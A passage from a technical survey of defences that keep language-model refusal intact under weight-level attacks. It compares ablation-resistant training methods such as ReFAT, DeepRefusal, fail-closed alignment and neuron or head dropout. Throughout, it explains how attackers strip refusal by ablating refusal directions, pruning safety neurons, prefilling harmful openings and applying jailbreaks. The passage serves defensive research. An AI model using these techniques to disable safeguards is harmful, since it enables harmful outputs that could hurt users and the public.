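| Two pathways, active only at the opening | Complies | Still refuses |

Recovery training could make refusal reach further into an answer just by making a single refusal direction act at more positions. Qi and colleagues did not ablate directions, so their results don't show whether this happens. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the two problems with separate loss terms. One trains refusal after an agreeable opening, as recovery training does, and another makes harmful and harmless prompts harder to tell apart along the refusal direction.

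### Why repeated openings concentrate refusal

The monotony of refusals may also explain why ablating one direction works so well. Labunets starts from the loss on the first token of a refusal, r. Let h be the final-layer activation just before the answer, and let w_v be the output vector for token v, whose dot product with h gives that token's score. The gradient of −log p(r) with respect to h is

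gradient = (sum over v of p_v w_v) − w_r

Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes h towards w_r and away from a weighted average of the vectors for the tokens the model currently expects. If every refusal begins with "I", training pushes h towards the same vector on every harmful prompt. If the expected tokens also differ only a little between prompts, the pushes point in nearly the same direction.

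Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank. Stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix with singular values s₁, s₂ and so on, largest first. Then

stable rank = (s₁² + s₂² + …) / s₁²

It equals 1 if all the vectors lie along one line, and n if they are spread equally over n perpendicular directions.

For the first tokens themselves the stable rank has a simple form. Give each of N training examples a row with a 1 in the column for its first token and 0 everywhere else, and call the matrix E. The entry of EᵀE for tokens j and k counts the examples whose first token is both j and k. That is zero unless j = k, when it is the number of examples that begin with k. EᵀE is therefore diagonal, and the squared singular values of E are these counts. They add up to N, so

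stable rank of E = N / (largest count) = 1 / (largest share of any opening)

Suppose seven refusals out of ten begin with "I", two with "Sorry" and one with "That". The squared singular values are 7, 2 and 1, so the stable rank is 10/7, or 1.43. It would be 1 if every refusal began with the same word, and 10 if ten openings were equally common. The stable rank depends only on the share of the most common opening, so adding rare openings doesn't change it if "I" keeps its 70 per cent share.

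"I cannot" and "I apologize" also count as one opening, because they share a first token. The Llama refusals that Qi and colleagues examined would score at most 1/0.961, or 1.04. The same chat model wrote the refusals used in their recovery training, which therefore probably made refusal reach further into the answer without making its openings more varied.

The lemma describes the training targets, but the model's activations need not follow them, because the model's predictions and all its layers come in between. A high stable rank would not prove that there are several pathways, since many directions can feed one mechanism. Experiments are needed to test whether varied openings make refusal harder to ablate.

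### Tests on OLMo 2 1B

Labunets first checked whether training on a refusal's first token moves activations along the refusal direction. The tests used 60 prompts at a time from seven datasets, with one tiny training step per prompt. Steps towards refusals moved the middle-layer activations along the refusal direction, while steps towards harmful answers or random English words moved them the opposite way. For refusals, the stable rank of these movements was between about 1 and 3, close to that of the refusal activations. At layer 7, the main axis of movement only partly matched the refusal direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.56.

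In the next tests, Labunets kept the model fixed and varied how the refusals opened. When Labunets paired 80 harmful prompts with refusals that had between 1 and 16 different first tokens, the stable rank of the gradients rose with the number of openings. Labunets then grouped prompts by how varied their recorded refusals were. The more varied groups had activations of higher stable rank, and ablation removed slightly less of their refusal. But the groups contained different prompts, so their subject matter could also explain these differences.

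Labunets avoided that problem by using the same 40 harmless chemistry questions in every fine-tuning run. The model was trained to refuse them with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 equally common first tokens, and training stopped when it refused at least 60 per cent. Models trained on more first tokens had activations of higher stable rank, and ablation reduced their refusal less. At the worst point in training, ablation cut refusal by 55 percentage points with 8 first tokens and by 37.5 with 16.

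This is good evidence that the opening of a refusal affects how concentrated the refusal signal is, but it comes from one small model and an artificial kind of refusal. Training used one example at a time, and the theory covers only supervised training on the first token. The attack removed a single direction, computed from the same prompts it was tested on, which favours the attacker. But Labunets did not test removing several directions, the obvious response to a signal spread over several. A loss of 37.5 points is still large, and Labunets considers varied refusals unlikely to be a complete defence.

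### Longer refusals

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, changed the whole refusal, not just its first word. "Abliteration" is a common name for an attack that ablates the refusal direction by editing the model's weights. For each of 4,289 harmful prompts, they had GPT-4o write a neutral overview of the topic, then an explicit refusal, then an ethical reason for it. They fine-tuned three chat models on these extended refusals and 5,711 ordinary harmless examples.

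They then ablated each model with every candidate direction and reported the one that removed the most refusal while leaving at least 70 per cent of answers coherent. Each cell gives a score before and after ablation, in per cent.

| Model | Refusal, original | Refusal, extended | MMLU, extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100.0 → 20.7 | 100.0 → 92.7 | 46.4 → 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1 → 15.1 | 100.0 → 90.9 | 65.0 → 64.5 |
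| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8 → 13.6 | 100.0 → 96.7 | 59.6 → 54.4 |

Ablation also harmed the general performance of the extended-refusal models more than that of the originals. Coherence fell to 89.1 per cent in the extended-refusal Llama but stayed at 100 in the original models. Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that the training spread refusal over many dimensions and entangled it with general ability. As evidence, they measured the distance between average harmful and harmless activations in the 1.5B model. Ablation shrank it by 38 per cent in the original and by 13 per cent after extended-refusal training. However, that distance concerns whether the model can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, which it can do without refusing.

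The experiment lacks a control group trained on the same prompts with short refusals, so the improvement might have come from adding thousands of refusals, regardless of their length. The refusal score can also count answers that contain no refusal. The judge classified answers only as safe or unsafe, so a harmless overview with no refusal after it would pass. Brugere and colleagues object to single harm scores in general because they count evasive and incoherent answers as safe.

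My main doubt concerns where the attack looked.

The attackers computed every direction from the prompt, before the answer began. At that point, a standard model is about to refuse, but an extended-refusal model is about to describe the topic and will explicitly refuse several sentences later. A direction computed just before that later refusal might remove it. The training may therefore have moved refusal deeper into the answer without adding a second pathway. Brugere and colleagues also note that extended refusal spreads refusal over token positions but has been tested only against the usual difference-of-averages attack. Newer attacks remove a whole set of local directions instead. Abu Shairah and colleagues did not test harmful fine-tuning either.

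### Three training methods compared

The training method matters as well as the wording of refusals. Nguyen and colleagues examined the internals of their Llama, Gemma and Qwen models after supervised training, supervised training with written reasoning, and ORPO. They ran a harmful prompt, replaced one component's output with its output on a harmless prompt, and measured how far the model moved from refusal towards compliance:

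effect = (patched score − harmful score) / (harmless score − harmful score)

The score is the gap between the logits of the most likely refusal and compliance tokens. An effect of 1 means replacing one component accounts for the whole difference in score between the two prompts, and a negative effect means the component works against refusal. The table summarises the strongest components in the most influential layers.

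| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | One attention head opposes refusal (−0.33) | Even spread (0.24 to 0.47) | Late MLPs dominate |
| Supervised, with reasoning | One MLP dominates (0.90) | Uneven, led by MLPs (−0.44 and 0.25) | One late MLP opposes refusal (−0.36) |
| Preference (ORPO) | Spread over several MLPs | Even spread (0.24 to 0.47) | Late MLPs dominate (up to 0.48) |

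None of the training methods spread refusal out in all three models. Whether refusal looks spread out also depends on the measure used. In Llama trained with reasoning, the refusal direction grew gradually from layer to layer, while with the other two methods it peaked in particular layers. But the reasoning-trained Llama also depended heavily on one MLP.

Nguyen and colleagues call Gemma's even spread redundant, but the components seem to each contribute part of the refusal rather than serve as backups. Each replacement moved the model a quarter to a half of the way to compliance. If the components could substitute for each other, replacing one should have had little effect.

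The researchers also tried to correct the models by adding the refusal direction to the activations, either at the five layers where the direction was largest or at the five where replacing activations had the greatest effect. Each cell gives the change in attack success on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, with the change in MMLU score in brackets.

| Model and training | Layers with the largest direction | Layers with the greatest effect |
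|---|---|---|
| Gemma, supervised | 43.2 → 35.2 (52.5 → 53.0) | 43.2 → 39.6 (53.5 → 55.5) |
| Gemma, with reasoning | 36.0 → 17.2 (43.0 → 42.5) | 38.0 → 32.8 (41.0 → 40.5) |
| Qwen, supervised | 32.8 → 5.6 (59.0 → 30.0) | 31.2 → 20.4 (58.5 → 59.0) |
| Qwen, ORPO | 16.4 → 7.6 (49.5 → 34.0) | 18.8 → 8.4 (57.0 → 56.5) |

Steering where the direction was largest usually blocked more attacks, but it ruined Qwen's general ability. In Llama, steering at half the strength used in the table cut MMLU scores to between 0 and 4 per cent. Guessing would score about 25 per cent, so the model had stopped giving usable answers.

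Steering the ORPO-trained Gemma by subtracting the direction also reduced over-refusal from 31.6 to 20.4 per cent, while attack success rose only from 3.2 to 4.0 per cent. Steering a single attention head in the same model slightly raised over-refusal. In the supervised Gemma, steering one head barely changed attack success, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to the Hydra effect. A simpler explanation is that one head carries only a small share of the refusal signal.

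They conclude that a developer would want refusal spread over many components, general ability that survives changes to refusal, and behaviour that small local edits can correct. None of their methods delivered all three. They observed this pattern in models of one size, using single steering runs and three methods that learn from fixed datasets. The measurements were also noisy, with 7 per cent of the harmless prompts switching from refusal to compliance between two runs of the same Gemma model.

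Part of the conflict should still persist in other models. If a developer can correct refusal by editing one component, an attacker with the weights can remove it the same way. Spreading refusal across more components makes it harder both to correct and to remove. There is no comparable reason for this spreading to damage general ability, so better training may reduce that part of the trade-off.

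## Training several refusal directions by removing them in turn

A developer who wants refusal to survive ablation can ablate the model's refusal direction during training while still training it to refuse harmful requests. This may add a second pathway beside the first, or it may move refusal to a new direction and leave the old one unused, so that the model again has only one pathway. In either case, the model still refuses when the old direction is removed, so that test alone cannot show that it has gained a backup.

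### Adversarial training in embeddings and activations

Training under ablation grew out of adversarial training, in which developers look for disturbances that make a model fail and train it to behave well in spite of them. Searching for hostile text is slow, because text changes only by whole tokens. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, instead disturbed the embeddings, which are the vectors a model assigns to a prompt's tokens before the first layer. Their method, CAT (continuous adversarial training), takes a harmful request x and spends ten gradient steps looking for a small disturbance δ that makes a harmful answer z more probable. It then adjusts the weights to lower

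loss = −log p(y | x + δ) + log p(z | x + δ) − log p(y′ | x′)

where y is a refusal and y′ is a helpful answer to a harmless request x′. An earlier method that trained on optimised text cost 299 times as much. Models trained with CAT also resisted attacks made of ordinary text, and *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives a partial explanation. In a simplified kind of transformer, larger disturbances in training lead to a lower bound on the error that hostile text can cause.

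Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the residual stream instead of the embeddings. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found that LAT concentrated refusal in fewer directions in Llama-2 7B. They split the differences in activation between 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts into perpendicular components. The two largest components accounted for 74 per cent of the variation after LAT, compared with 54 per cent in the original chat model and 49 per cent in a version trained on perturbed embeddings. When they ablated each model's own refusal direction, the embedding-trained version still refused 38 per cent of harmful requests, the original 20 per cent and the LAT version 17 per cent, though the gap between the last two is within the margin of error.

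### Hardening refusal against the loss of one direction

Neither method looks for the refusal direction. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, had a reason to target it. They found that four kinds of jailbreak all push activations away from the refusal direction, and that putting the lost component back disables them. Ablation could therefore stand in for jailbreaks during training, at much lower cost. Their method, ReFAT, recomputes the direction for each layer every four training steps, from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. It removes these directions on about half of the occasions when the model sees harmful requests:

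loss = −½ log p(y | x, directions removed) − ½ log p(y | x) − log p(y′ | x′)

After this training, the success rate of ablation fell from 53.3 to 10.4 per cent on Llama 3 8B and from 92.8 to 18.8 per cent on Gemma 7B. Training on the same refusals without ablation reduced it only to 50.8 and 44.2 per cent, respectively. In the examples Yu and colleagues give, the ablated ReFAT model still opens in a chatty, agreeable tone and then refuses.

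DeepRefusal, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, computes one direction r before training and never updates it. It removes r at random places instead. With r scaled to length 1, the activation at layer l and token t becomes

h′ = h − Q M (r·h) r

Q is drawn once for each layer and M once for each token at that layer. Each equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so with p = 0.5 the direction is removed from a given token at a given layer a quarter of the time. DeepRefusal also trains the model to refuse after the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, much like the recovery training of Qi and colleagues.

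On Llama 3 8B, this cut the success rate of ablation from 92.5 to 0.2 per cent. On Llama-2 7B, removing the original model's direction from the trained model had no effect, but removing a new direction computed from the trained model succeeded on 36.9 per cent of requests. On those requests, the original direction did not make up for the loss of the new one, so refusal seems to have partly moved to the new direction rather than gained a backup.

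On Llama 3 8B, Xie and colleagues found that ablation still succeeded on 73.5 per cent of requests with p = 0.3 but on only 3.3 per cent with p = 0.5. However, over-refusal also rose, from 20 per cent with no ablation in training to 28.5 per cent at p = 0.5 and 49.5 per cent at p = 1.

Both methods let a model meet the training objective without learning several refusal directions at once. DeepRefusal always removes the same direction, so the model can refuse using any other. ReFAT updates the direction it removes when refusal shifts to a new one, but the model can then use the old direction again.

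### The fail-closed algorithm

Coalson and Hong close this way out by keeping every direction they have found switched off. They call the aim fail-closed alignment, after safety systems that deny access when a part breaks. The algorithm runs for ten rounds, each with the same steps:

1. Search the current model for a refusal direction, using the gradient search of Wollschläger and colleagues.
2. Add it to the directions from earlier rounds, and compute a matrix Q whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the same space.
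3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests with that whole space removed, while keeping its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

The removal applies to every layer and token:

h′ = h − QQᵀh

Suppose the residual stream has three dimensions, and two rounds have found r₁ = (1, 0, 0) and r₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Together they span the plane of the first two dimensions, so the columns of Q are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Removing both columns from a harmful prompt's activation h = (5, 5, 2) leaves (0, 0, 2), so only the third dimension can still carry a refusal signal. Removing r₂ alone would leave (0.8, −0.6, 2), which still has a component of 0.8 along r₁ that training could use again. Removing r₁ and then r₂ would leave (−2.4, 1.8, 2), because subtracting r₂ reintroduces a component along r₁. The columns of Q are perpendicular, so removing one does not reintroduce a component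 along the other.

For a harmful request x and a refusal y, the safety loss is

safety loss = −sum over t of log p(y_t | x, earlier tokens of y, directions removed)

For a harmless request, nothing is removed. The loss measures how far the model's predictions p have moved from the original model's predictions p₀, over all possible next tokens v:

harmless loss = sum over t of [sum over v of p₀(v) log(p₀(v) / p(v))]

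Coalson and Hong train the model to minimise the average safety loss plus λ times the average harmless loss, with λ set to 1. Without the harmless loss, Gemma 2 2B answered only 40.8 per cent of harmless requests. With λ = 2 it answered 94.5 per cent, while attack success rose from 0.1 to 1.8 per cent.

The training set has 5,000 harmful requests and 4,700 harmless ones. The original model writes the refusals, because refusals from another model would also teach it that model's style. In a test on Gemma 2 2B, using the model's own answers instead of ready-made ones cut attack success by almost half.

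The search in step 1 accepts a new direction if more than 0.00001 of its length lies outside the space spanned by the earlier ones. This excludes almost nothing except exact repeats, since a direction can pass at an angle of less than a thousandth of a degree to that space. The test therefore guarantees that the ten directions are linearly independent, but this is almost no evidence about whether they belong to separate pathways.

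### Jailbreaks, over-refusal and cost

Coalson and Hong tested Llama-2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Qwen2.5 14B against six jailbreaks. Some optimise a prompt against the target model, and others use fixed templates, persuasive rewording or reversed word order. The table gives averages over the five models, in per cent except for the last two columns. The XSTest column, calculated from the per-model results, gives the share of harmless XSTest prompts answered. The last column counts forward passes per weight update, and each method needs the same number of backward passes.

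| Training | Attack success | XSTest answered | General tests | Conversation (0–10) | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.4 | 92.4 | 63.4 | 6.6 | – |
| Recovery training | 11.1 | 58.8 | 55.4 | 4.9 | 1 |
| CAT | 4.5 | 46.4 | 62.7 | 5.6 | 11 |
| LAT | 2.1 | 61.2 | 62.1 | 5.9 | 11 |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3 | 59.6 | 62.8 | 5.8 | 1 |
| Fail-closed | 1.6 | 79.6 | 62.9 | 6.3 | 2 |

Fail-closed training had the lowest attack success, but its lead over LAT is only 0.44 percentage points and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051). Its advantage in usefulness is clearer, as its models answered far more of the XSTest prompts than the other defended models did. The compliance rate of 88.5 per cent that Coalson and Hong report averages XSTest with ordinary requests that almost every model answers. On XSTest alone, the training still raised over-refusal from about 8 to 20 per cent.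 The test used only 50 prompts per model.

ReFAT is missing from the comparison because Coalson and Hong could not reliably reproduce its published results.

Recovery training has a poor average mainly because of Gemma 2 9B, where reversed word order succeeded on 82 per cent of requests. This attack cut the activation along the model's refusal direction by 96.4 per cent. Restoring that activation reduced attack success to zero, while adding a random vector of the same size left attack success at 80 per cent, so the recovery-trained model still depended heavily on one direction. The same attack succeeded on 21.5 per cent of requests against the fail-closed version of Gemma 2 9B, and on none against the LAT and DeepRefusal versions.

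Granite 4.1 8B, a 2026 model, shows a similar trade-off. Fail-closed training lowered average attack success from 46 to 1.9 per cent, and DeepRefusal to 0.7 per cent. But the fail-closed model answered all the XSTest prompts, while the DeepRefusal model answered 38 per cent.

Counting passes per update understates the compute the method needs, because it goes through its data ten times. Even so, ten rounds on about 10,000 examples add little to the training of a modern model. Developers could also use fewer rounds or less data. On Gemma 2 2B, attack success stopped falling after about seven rounds, and using a quarter of the data in each round left it at 2.2 per cent instead of 1.1.

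### What removing all ten directions can establish

The main evidence for several pathways comes from Llama 3 8B. Coalson and Hong removed first r₁, then r₁ and r₂, and so on up to all ten directions. Removing all ten raised attack success from 0 to only 1 per cent. When they repeated the test on a variant whose training had removed only the newest direction in each round, attack success rose to 97 per cent. They conclude that the ten directions produce refusal redundantly.

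The comparison shows that training under joint removal has a large effect. It is weaker evidence about the ten directions themselves, because removing all of them recreates the condition of the last round of training. Unlike the variant, the model had already learned to refuse under that condition.

The model still refuses after all ten directions are removed, so something else must also be producing refusals. This makes the rest of the curve hard to interpret. If the model still refuses after losing r₁ to r₃, the cause could be r₄, r₇ or this other mechanism. A model with only its original direction and one late addition could produce the same flat line.

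The model could also learn to refuse in response to the removal itself, because training applies the removal to every harmful request and to no harmless ones. This shortcut cannot explain the jailbreak results, where nothing is removed, but it could explain some of the refusals in the ten-direction test. Checking whether the model still answers harmless requests with the ten directions removed would test for this, but Coalson and Hong report only attack success under removal. DeepRefusal avoids the problem by ablating its direction on harmless requests as well.

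Adding the directions one at a time gives further evidence, but only that a direction is enough to cause refusal when it is added. In Llama 3 8B, five of the ten directions made the model refuse more than a fifth of harmless requests, and three of those made it refuse over 90 per cent. Results for the two Gemma models were similar. However, *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) found that several distinct directions give comparable control over refusal in ordinary models too, which is consistent with the cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found. The variant with 97 per cent attack success also had five directions that caused refusal when added, so this test cannot distinguish a redundant model from a fragile one.

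The model may barely use the later directions. On harmful prompts, r₁ to r₅ had an average cosine similarity of 0.07 to 0.08 with Llama 3's activations, two to three times as high as on harmless prompts. For r₆ to r₁₀, the similarity was close to zero. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds push refusal into nonlinear computations that no single direction captures. That would fit the result of removing all ten directions, and it would mean that r₆ to r₁₀ do not describe how the model normally refuses.

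The five active directions also weaken together. Optimised suffixes reduced all of them by 10 to 15 per cent. Two other attacks cut r₁ and r₂ by 53 to 58 per cent and r₃ to r₅ by 25 to 45 per cent. Coalson and Hong stress that no attack fully suppressed all five, which probably helps explain the low attack success. But if the pathways failed for fully separate reasons, the same prompt would not weaken them all.

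### Ablating a newly found direction

Searching the finished model again is a more realistic test than removing the developer's list of directions, because an attacker would not use that list. Coalson and Hong searched with both the difference of averages and the gradient search, and removed each resulting direction separately. On Llama 3 8B, removing the direction from the gradient search gave an attack success of 17 per cent, higher than removing all ten old directions. For the requests where this attack succeeded, whatever the ten directions still contributed was not enough to sustain refusal.

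The other fail-closed models, Llama-2 7B and both Gemma models, did better, with attack success of at most 1.5 per cent whichever direction was removed. Averaged over four models and both kinds of direction, attack success was 2.5 per cent for fail-closed training, compared with 5.5 per cent for CAT, 12 per cent for both DeepRefusal and recovery training, and 22 per cent for LAT.

CAT's results don't fit the redundancy explanation well. CAT never looks for a refusal direction or removes one, yet it came second, and it did as well as fail-closed training on Gemma 2 2B. Xhonneux and colleagues also trained it with the same short apology as the answer to every harmful request. If Labunets's argument about repeated openings is right, that should have concentrated refusal and made it easier to ablate.

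Different groups also report widely different success rates for ablation. The table gives the rates on Llama 3 8B, in per cent, from the studies that introduced ReFAT, DeepRefusal and fail-closed training.

| Training | ReFAT study | DeepRefusal study | Fail-closed study, difference of averages | Fail-closed study, gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.3 | 92.5 | 92.0 | 93.0 |
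| CAT | 36.5 | – | 0.0 | 13.5 |
| LAT | 45.0 | 91.0 | 51.5 | 23.5 |
| ReFAT | 10.4 | – | – | – |
| DeepRefusal | – | 0.2 | 16.0 | 37.5 |
| Fail-closed | – | – | 0.0 | 17.0 |

Prompts and judges differed, and Yu and colleagues set the removed component to its harmless average instead of zero. For CAT, another likely reason is that Coalson and Hong's model refused far more often, answering 18 per cent of XSTest prompts compared with 96.6 per cent for Yu and colleagues' model. A model that refuses nearly anything suspicious may be hard to ablate because even a weak signal of harm is enough to trigger refusal. Ablation would then fail even without a backup refusal pathway. This explains less about Gemma 2 2B, where the CAT model answered 64 per cent.

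The groups that proposed ReFAT, DeepRefusal and fail-closed training each reported the lowest or only attack success rate for their own method. DeepRefusal's rate rose from 0.2 to 37.5 per cent, which suggests how much a new search can change the result. When Xie and colleagues recomputed the direction during training, as ReFAT does, ablation still succeeded on 75.8 per cent of requests.

Some defences resist ablation by making the attacker's estimate of the refusal direction less accurate. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, edits the weights to replace the activations that cause refusal with random stand-ins, then corrects the later components that read them. After ablation, refusal was 2.2 points higher than in the undefended model on Llama 3 8B and 14.7 points higher on Gemma 2 9B. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) uses decoy directions for a similar purpose.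 Neither defence requires the model to have a second way to refuse, and a better estimate could expose the one it has.

The information an attacker needs may well survive such training. Brugere and colleagues object that earlier defences harden refusal against one estimated direction but leave harmful and harmless prompts easy to separate. Even training that brings the average representations of the two groups together may not be enough. *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?* (2026) points out that a probe can still tell new harmful and harmless prompts apart when the measured gap between the averages is small.

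A direct test of independence would keep one of the ten directions, disable the other nine, and also disable whatever still causes refusals after all ten are removed. If the model still refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, the remaining direction would count as an independent pathway. Nobody has reported this result for a fail-closed model. Existing tests support the narrower claim that refusal in these models depends less on any single direction than it did before.

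### Damage the training did not rehearse

Coalson and Hong also tested the models by removing neurons, which they had not done in training. They removed increasing numbers of neurons that mattered on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones. Three of the four original models reached an attack success rate of 85 per cent while losing less than 8 per cent of their accuracy on general tests. The fail-closed models lost about 19 per cent before reaching the same rate. This suggests that refusal had become more spread out, or more entangled with general ability. However, attack success was measured by searching responses for stock refusal phrases, so gibberish from a badly damaged model would count as a successful attack.

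Supplying the start of a harmful answer exposed a clearer weakness. Fail-closed training lowered attack success from 49.6 to 21.7 per cent, averaged over the five models and openings of 5 to 25 tokens. After training, attack success was at or below 5.5 per cent in both Gemma models and Qwen, but between 83.5 and 87.5 per cent in Llama 3 8B. Llama 3 8B had kept refusing with all ten directions removed, so an agreeable opening can make whatever refusal pathways it has fail together.

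The DeepRefusal experiments suggest that a developer who trains a model under ablation also needs examples in which the model refuses partway through a harmful answer. When Xie and colleagues left out these examples, their Llama 3 8B resisted ablation completely, but attacks that supplied the opening of a harmful answer succeeded on 83.7 per cent of requests. With the examples included, the figure was 0.4 per cent.

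## Training refusal to spread across neurons and attention heads

Fail-closed training removes directions from the residual stream, regardless of which components wrote them. Other researchers disable attention heads or neurons during training, so that the model has to learn to refuse with different ones. They were responding to findings such as those of Chen and colleagues, who reproduced most of the effect of safety training through about 5 per cent of a model's neurons. Someone with the weights can look for such a group and prune it by permanently setting its outputs to zero.

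### Dropping attention heads at random

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, first measured how much refusal depends on particular heads. For each harmful prompt, they scored head h by how far its output O_h at the last token extends along the refusal direction r:

s_h = |O_h · r| / |r|

If r = (3, 4) and a head writes (1, 2), its score is 11/5 = 2.2. A head that writes (−1, −2) gets the same score because the formula ignores the sign, so the ranking mixes heads that promote refusal with heads that oppose it.

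Llama-2 7B has 1,024 heads, and a few of them ranked in the top 50 for all 50 test prompts. Ablating the top-ranked heads made all four models tested answer harmful requests, but ablating about 200 left the output too short or incoherent to judge. With 200 heads ablated, 46 per cent of Qwen 7B's answers began with an apology for not understanding the request, compared with none when 50 were ablated. Huang and colleagues treat these answers as confusion, although a judge that looks only for harm would count them as safe.

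Their training method, attention head dropout (AHD), does not use the ranking. On harmful examples, it switches off each head with probability 0.5, doubles the output of the remaining heads to keep the expected total the same, and trains the model to give its usual refusal y. Harmless examples run with every head on:

loss = 0.2 × mean of [−log p(y | x, heads dropped)] + 0.8 × mean of [−log p(y′ | x′)]

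Random dropout encourages a model to learn backup refusal heads, but only a limited number. If n heads can each produce refusal alone, and dropout disables each head independently with probability 0.5, it disables all of them with probability 0.5ⁿ. This is 6 per cent for four heads and 0.1 per cent for ten, so an eleventh would barely reduce the training loss. But an attacker who can identify those ten heads can disable refusal by removing only 1 per cent of the model's heads.

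After AHD, harmful answers increased much more slowly as Huang and colleagues removed top-ranked heads. The success rate of one strong jailbreak, which evolves a prompt over many rounds, fell from between 71 and 100 per cent to at most 2 per cent in three models and to 21 per cent in Qwen2 7B. MMLU scores fell by at most 1.2 points, and over-refusal hardly changed. Huang and colleagues compared the trained models only with the originals, so their results do not separate the effect of dropout from that of extra refusal training.

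### Ranking neurons

A model has hundreds of thousands of MLP neurons, and most neuron-level methods first pick out the ones that seem to matter for refusal. SafeNeuron, a method from early 2026, selects neurons that score highly on either of two measures. One is how well a neuron's activations separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the other is the size and direction of the change in its average activation.

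NeuronGuard, which Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) introduced in a paper of the same name, fits a classifier to the activations h at each layer:

P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

It then selects the 5 per cent of the layer's neurons that have the largest weights in w. Both methods find neurons that respond to harm, but these neurons may not help the model refuse.

Distributed safety alignment (DSA), from Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, estimates each neuron's effect on refusal instead. Let L be the loss on a refusal and a_i the activation of neuron i. Setting the neuron to zero changes its activation by −a_i, so it changes the loss by roughly −a_i times the gradient. The score averages this estimate over prompts and tokens, counting only increases in the loss:

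S_i = mean of max(0, −a_i × ∂L/∂a_i)

If a neuron has an activation of 2 and a gradient of −0.3, removing it should raise the refusal loss by about 0.6, so its score is 0.6. If the gradient is +0.3 instead, removing the neuron should lower the loss, so its score is 0. This ranking is closer to a causal test than the other two, but a dormant backup still scores about zero.

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* addresses both problems, but only for finding neurons, not for training a model. It uses a classifier to shortlist about a thousand neurons and tests each one by replacing its activation. It then repeats both steps with the confirmed neurons disabled, which exposes backup neurons.

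### Freezing, masking and re-ranking

SafeNeuron freezes the weights of the selected neurons during preference training, so only the rest of the model can change. However, the frozen neurons still contribute to the model's output, so the model never has to refuse without them during training.

Masking, which sets the selected activations to zero, gives the rest of the model a stronger training signal. In supervised training, the size of the gradient on a target token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. If working neurons already give the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.99, then 1 − p is 0.01. If masking them lowers the probability to 0.2, then 1 − p is 0.8, and the gradient is 80 times as large. SafeNeuron's preference loss works differently, so these numbers only illustrate the advantage of masking.

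DSA masks the 8,000 highest-scoring neurons throughout training, about 1.5 per cent of the MLP neurons in Qwen2.5-7B. With only a fixed mask, refusal could settle in another small group. DSA therefore also drops each remaining neuron with probability 0.15, drawn afresh for every token, and scales up the others to compensate. It trains only the MLP weights, with this loss:

loss = mean of [−log p(y | x, neurons disabled)] + 0.5 × mean of [−log p(y′ | x′, neurons disabled)]

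Xie, Shi and colleagues explain mathematically why the dropout should help. They treat the strength of refusal as a sum of contributions c_j from individual neurons. Dropout with probability p makes this sum vary from one draw to the next:

variance = p/(1 − p) × (sum of c_j²)

The loss rises faster when refusal weakens than it falls when refusal strengthens, so variance increases the average loss. Suppose the contributions must add up to 10, and the variance is 0.176 times the sum of their squares. If one neuron supplies the full 10, the variance is 17.6. If 100 neurons supply 0.1 each, it is about 0.18. Training therefore favours the second arrangement, in which removing any five neurons lowers the total by only 0.5. However, none of the 100 neurons could produce refusal alone, so they aren't backups for one another.

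NeuronGuard relies on re-ranking. Every 200 training steps, it refits the classifiers and masks the new top 5 per cent in each layer. Its loss on a harmful request has three parts:

loss = −log p(y | x) − log p(y | x, neurons masked) + D(masked, normal)

D is the divergence between the model's predictions with and without the mask. NeuronGuard is meant for developers fine-tuning a model for some other task, so it also adds that task's loss. If the two gradients conflict, it picks one at random and removes the part that opposes the other.

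When refusal moves to new neurons, NeuronGuard's re-ranking finds them, but NeuronGuard then unmasks the old ones. So refusal could in principle alternate between two groups of neurons. ReFAT has the same weakness, but fail-closed training does not.

*Mask2Shield*, by Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026), uses a fixed mask with no dropout. It masks the selected neurons for the first 50 tokens of a refusal and trains the unmasked model to match its original answers to harmless requests. Ying and colleagues compare this to language shifting to the right side of the brain in children with early damage to the left. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose, and the model also regains its masked neurons when training ends.

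| Method | Parts disabled in training | Ranking | Updates | Disabled on harmless prompts too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHD | Random half of attention heads | None | New random draw | No |
| SafeNeuron | None (selected neurons frozen) | Differences in activation | None | – |
| Mask2Shield | Selected neurons | Harm classifier | None | No |
| DSA | 8,000 neurons and a random 15% of the rest | Estimated effect on refusal | Random part only | Yes |
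| NeuronGuard | 5% of neurons in each layer | Harm classifier | Every 200 steps | No |

The last column matters because a model trained with parts disabled only on harmful prompts could learn to refuse whenever it is damaged. Fail-closed training carries the same risk.

### Results after pruning

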